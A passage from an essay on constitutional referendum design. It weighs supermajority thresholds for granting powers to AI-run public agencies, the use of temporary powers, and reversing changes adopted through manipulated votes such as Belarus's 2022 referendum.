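| One city uses AI to sort benefit claims for a year | The trial expires and officials keep their jobs | Ordinary council vote |
| National agencies operate for three years | Parliament can end them, and trained officials remain | Tested question, assembly, campaign limits and a simple majority |
| Agencies receive a standing power and replace officials | Voters would have to rebuild the old service | Full sequence |
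| Agencies also run elections or choose judges | Voters may lose the means to undo it | Remove these powers from the proposal |

The last proposal would corrupt the reconfirmation vote, so no threshold in the first vote could make it safe.

The Venice Commission accepts special majorities for matters of fundamental constitutional significance. Florida's fund hardly needs a special majority, because a later vote could shrink it.

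Governments will tend to describe their proposals as reversible. The full sequence should therefore apply unless the text sets an expiry date and requires keeping enough trained officials to resume the work. This gives drafters a reason to make powers temporary. To stop governments from renewing temporary powers indefinitely, the full sequence should also apply once a power's total duration exceeds, say, three years.

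Temporary powers also help with a problem Elster describes. Countries usually write constitutions during crises, when threats and passion make careful reasoning hardest, but without a crisis they may never agree on anything. A government facing the collapse of its benefits system won't wait ten months, but an expiring power would let it use the agencies while the longer procedure runs.

### When the existing law came from manipulation

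High thresholds protect existing law even when it doesn't deserve protection. In 2004, Belarus amended its constitution to let the president seek re-election indefinitely. Before another constitutional referendum in February 2022, the authorities imprisoned activists and opinion leaders, so voters had no genuine public debate, according to *The Opinion of the CoE Venice Commission on the February Constitutional Referendum*. A 60% requirement for later changes would protect the results of such votes.

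Requiring only a simple majority to withdraw a power solves part of this problem. But if a manipulated vote abolished an independent court, restoring the court would grant a power, so it would need a 60% majority. An exception should let a simple majority reverse any change that expanded executive power or removed a check on it, unless that change had passed the full sequence. Nobody would have to prove that the earlier vote was manipulated. The exception would also expose some honestly adopted laws to repeal, but repealing them would only restore an earlier limit on the government.

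Incumbents may still refuse to hold the vote. Some US states avoid this by asking voters at regular intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. Snider argues in *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* that well-financed groups have less control over a convention's proposals than over ballot initiatives, because any delegate can suggest a reform.

A fixed calendar helps little where the government imprisons its opponents or ignores the courts. Reformers there may have to act outside the official procedure, as the Philadelphia Convention did, and they will face the regress again. Elster notes that once constituent assemblies exist, they believe they are all-powerful. Reformers could show some restraint by announcing their ratification rules before drafting the new constitution, letting supporters of the old regime campaign against it, and asking voters to confirm it again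 a few years later.
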